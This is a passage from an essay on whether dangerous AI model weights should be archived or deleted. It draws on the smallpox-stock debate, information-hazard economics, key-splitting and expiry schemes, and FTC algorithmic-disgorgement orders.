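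Smallpox becomes more dangerous with time because people are no longer vaccinated against it, while the danger from an AI model usually falls as other models catch up and it becomes less exceptional. Keeping old weights is therefore easier to defend than keeping old virus samples, provided that the early years pass safely.

An international body also approves each smallpox experiment and sends inspectors. If Anthropic or OpenAI stored a dangerous model, the company's own staff would decide who could study it and whether the safeguards were good enough, unless a government stepped in.

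### When information itself does harm

The information people get from a stored system could do harm, as well as the system itself. This seems to contradict Good's theorem that free information never makes people worse off on average if they use it well.

In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can make everyone worse off by destroying insurance. Suppose Ann and Ben each have $100,000 and know that one of them, with equal odds, will develop an illness that costs $100,000 to treat. They agree to split the bill, so each will have $50,000 left. If they learn from an archived medical model who will fall ill before they make the agreement, the healthy one has no reason to share. One ends up with $100,000 and the other with nothing. The average is the same, but anyone who prefers a certain $50,000 to a coin toss for $100,000 would vote against using the model.

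The proof of Good's theorem assumes that the option someone would have chosen without the information is still available once they have it. In this example it isn't, because sharing the bill takes two people and one of them now refuses. If the prediction also led to an early cure, the information might be worth having despite the lost insurance.

Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will harm people or help someone harm them. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. Smallpox sequences are already public, and at the 2024 meeting Russia's representative called for measures to prevent their illegal use. Bostrom also describes "attention hazards", where pointing out the importance of a known fact is itself dangerous. Researchers who announced that an archived model contained an unusually easy recipe for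 a toxin would create an attention hazard even if they never published the recipe.

Good's theorem doesn't apply in these cases because it requires the information to be free. A company that learns the recipe has to pay to keep it secret and may fail. If the average loss from both is 10 and the knowledge is worth 8, the company is better off not learning the recipe.

*Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, published in January 2026, makes a broader claim about situations in which people's beliefs can trigger a permanent collapse, such as a bank run. Suppose customers withdraw their money if they think the chance that their bank is sound is below 60%, and any large withdrawal destroys the bank. They currently put the chance at 70%, so if they learn nothing more, they leave their money in and the bank survives. If a perfect test becomes public, there is a 30% chance that it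 shows the bank is unsound, in which case they withdraw their money and the bank collapses.

Good's theorem assumes that observing something does not change it. Publishing the bank's test results changes the bank, much as Costello used up the match by testing it. An archived model could cause the same problem if it revealed a flaw in many banks' software and customers rushed to withdraw their money before anyone could fix the flaw.

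The paper claims that near such a threshold more precise information always makes collapse more likely, but this seems to hold only on the safe side of the threshold. If customers initially think there is a 50% chance that the bank is sound, they will withdraw unless they learn something, so a perfect test would save the bank half the time. One of the paper's calculations also appears to have the wrong sign. The paper says that the chance of an investor panicking when conditions are good rises to 1 as the signals become exact, but the formula makes it fall to 0. The paper also measures success only by survival, and keeping an unsound bank open is not obviously good.

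In all these cases, the harm depends on who learns what and when, which is mainly a reason to control the findings. For example, a company could study the old system and tell only the banks that need to fix their software. Harmful information is a reason to delete the system only if the company cannot keep the findings or the weights away from people who would misuse them.

### Between keeping and deleting

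A developer that is worried about a model can also choose something between an ordinary archive and complete deletion.

| Measure | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Offline storage | Stops theft over a network | Insiders and burglars can still take the file |
| Split keys | No single key holder can unlock the file | Losing too many parts destroys the archive |
| Expiry date | Ends the risk once little is left to learn | Rules out later uses that nobody foresaw |
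| Records or partial copies | A thief does not get a working model | Researchers cannot run new experiments on the whole model |

An archive stored offline is not connected to any other network. Where that is impractical, a very slow connection helps, because weights are large. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes over a one-megabit-per-second link would take about 144 days, which gives the staff time to notice. Researchers who want to study a model must load it onto chips in readable form, so those sessions need at least as much protection as the archive. Another reader of Haggstrom's essay proposed an offline facility of this sort for dangerous models, with a date for permanent deletion.

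Splitting the key means dividing it mathematically among several people. Suppose five people each hold a part, and any three parts can unlock the archive, while two reveal nothing. If each holder has a 2% chance of leaking a part and their failures are independent, the chance that three or more leak is about 0.008%, compared with 2% for one person holding the whole key. If each also has a 5% chance of losing a part, the chance that the archive becomes unreadable is about 0.12%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, because if all five holders use the same faulty software, one attacker may get every part.

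Encryption also makes deletion easier. If every copy of the file is encrypted, three of the five holders can make all the copies unreadable, including forgotten backups, by destroying their parts of the key. This does not work for copies made before the encryption, or if a holder has secretly kept a duplicate of their part.

An expiry date makes sense when the value of studying a system falls faster than the risk of keeping it. Suppose what people could learn from a company's model is worth $4 million in the first year and this value halves each year, while storage and the risk of theft together cost $700,000 a year. The third year is worth $1 million and the fourth only $500,000, so the company should delete the model after three years, for a net gain of $4.9 million. If it keeps the model for ten years, the net gain falls to about $1 million.

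The smallpox deadline failed because governments could extend it whenever there was more research to do. A company could instead commit to deleting the model on the expiry date unless people outside the research team approve an extension. But under the same rule, governments might have destroyed the smallpox stocks in 1999, more than twenty years before the mpox outbreak, and a company could not recover a model it deleted too early.

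Keeping partial copies also has a precedent. In 1986, a WHO committee noted that scientists could put variola's genes into bacteria in an inactive form and keep those for future study. Today, laboratories other than the two official ones may hold no more than 20% of the genome. A developer could similarly keep only some of a model's layers, so that researchers could examine those layers but not run the whole model. The number that would be safe to keep is uncertain, because a thief might be able to train replacements for the missing layers.

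Removing only the dangerous knowledge would be better still, but this is difficult. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist quoted by Pastis, said in 2023 that removing part of the data from a trained system required retraining it from scratch. Even if newer methods do better, the developer would have to show that nobody could restore the removed knowledge.

The simplest compromise is to learn as much as possible from a system and then delete it. Scientists did this with the smallpox vials found in 2014. They sequenced the six live samples, discovered a new strain, and then destroyed the vials in front of witnesses. A company could run every test it can think of on a dangerous model, record the results and the model's internal activity, and then destroy the weights. This works well for questions people already have, but it can't answer questions they think of later, which are usually the reason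 for keeping a model.

### When a regulator orders deletion

Deletion can serve purposes unrelated to a system's danger. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order a company that has broken the law to delete an entire AI model, a remedy known as "algorithmic disgorgement". The FTC used this power against Everalbum, which had trained a facial recognition system on people's biometric data without their permission. Pastis reported in 2023 that the FTC had used it only a handful of times.

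The value of the information in a model is a poor defence against an order to delete it for being trained on misused data. If that defence worked, companies would have a reason to misuse data, and the most profitable violations would be the least likely to lead to deletion. Sam Altman has reportedly said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so the threat of losing a model is a strong deterrent.

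The case is harder when the developer did nothing wrong. In one example from Pastis, the Stanford researcher James Zou had trained a model on health data from UK Biobank, a large medical database, when some participants withdrew their consent. They had a right to withdraw, but removing their data meant retraining the model. If it had been the only model to find a way to predict a serious disease, other patients would have had a strong interest in keeping it. A regulator could reasonably allow time to extract and test the finding before the model was deleted, as long as what the developer kept revealed nothing about the people who had withdrawn.

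A deletion order also works only if the company can find every copy. AWS's cheapest archive stores each file at three or more sites, and a developer may have its own backups. A company that has taken care to preserve a model will therefore find it harder to prove that the model is gone.
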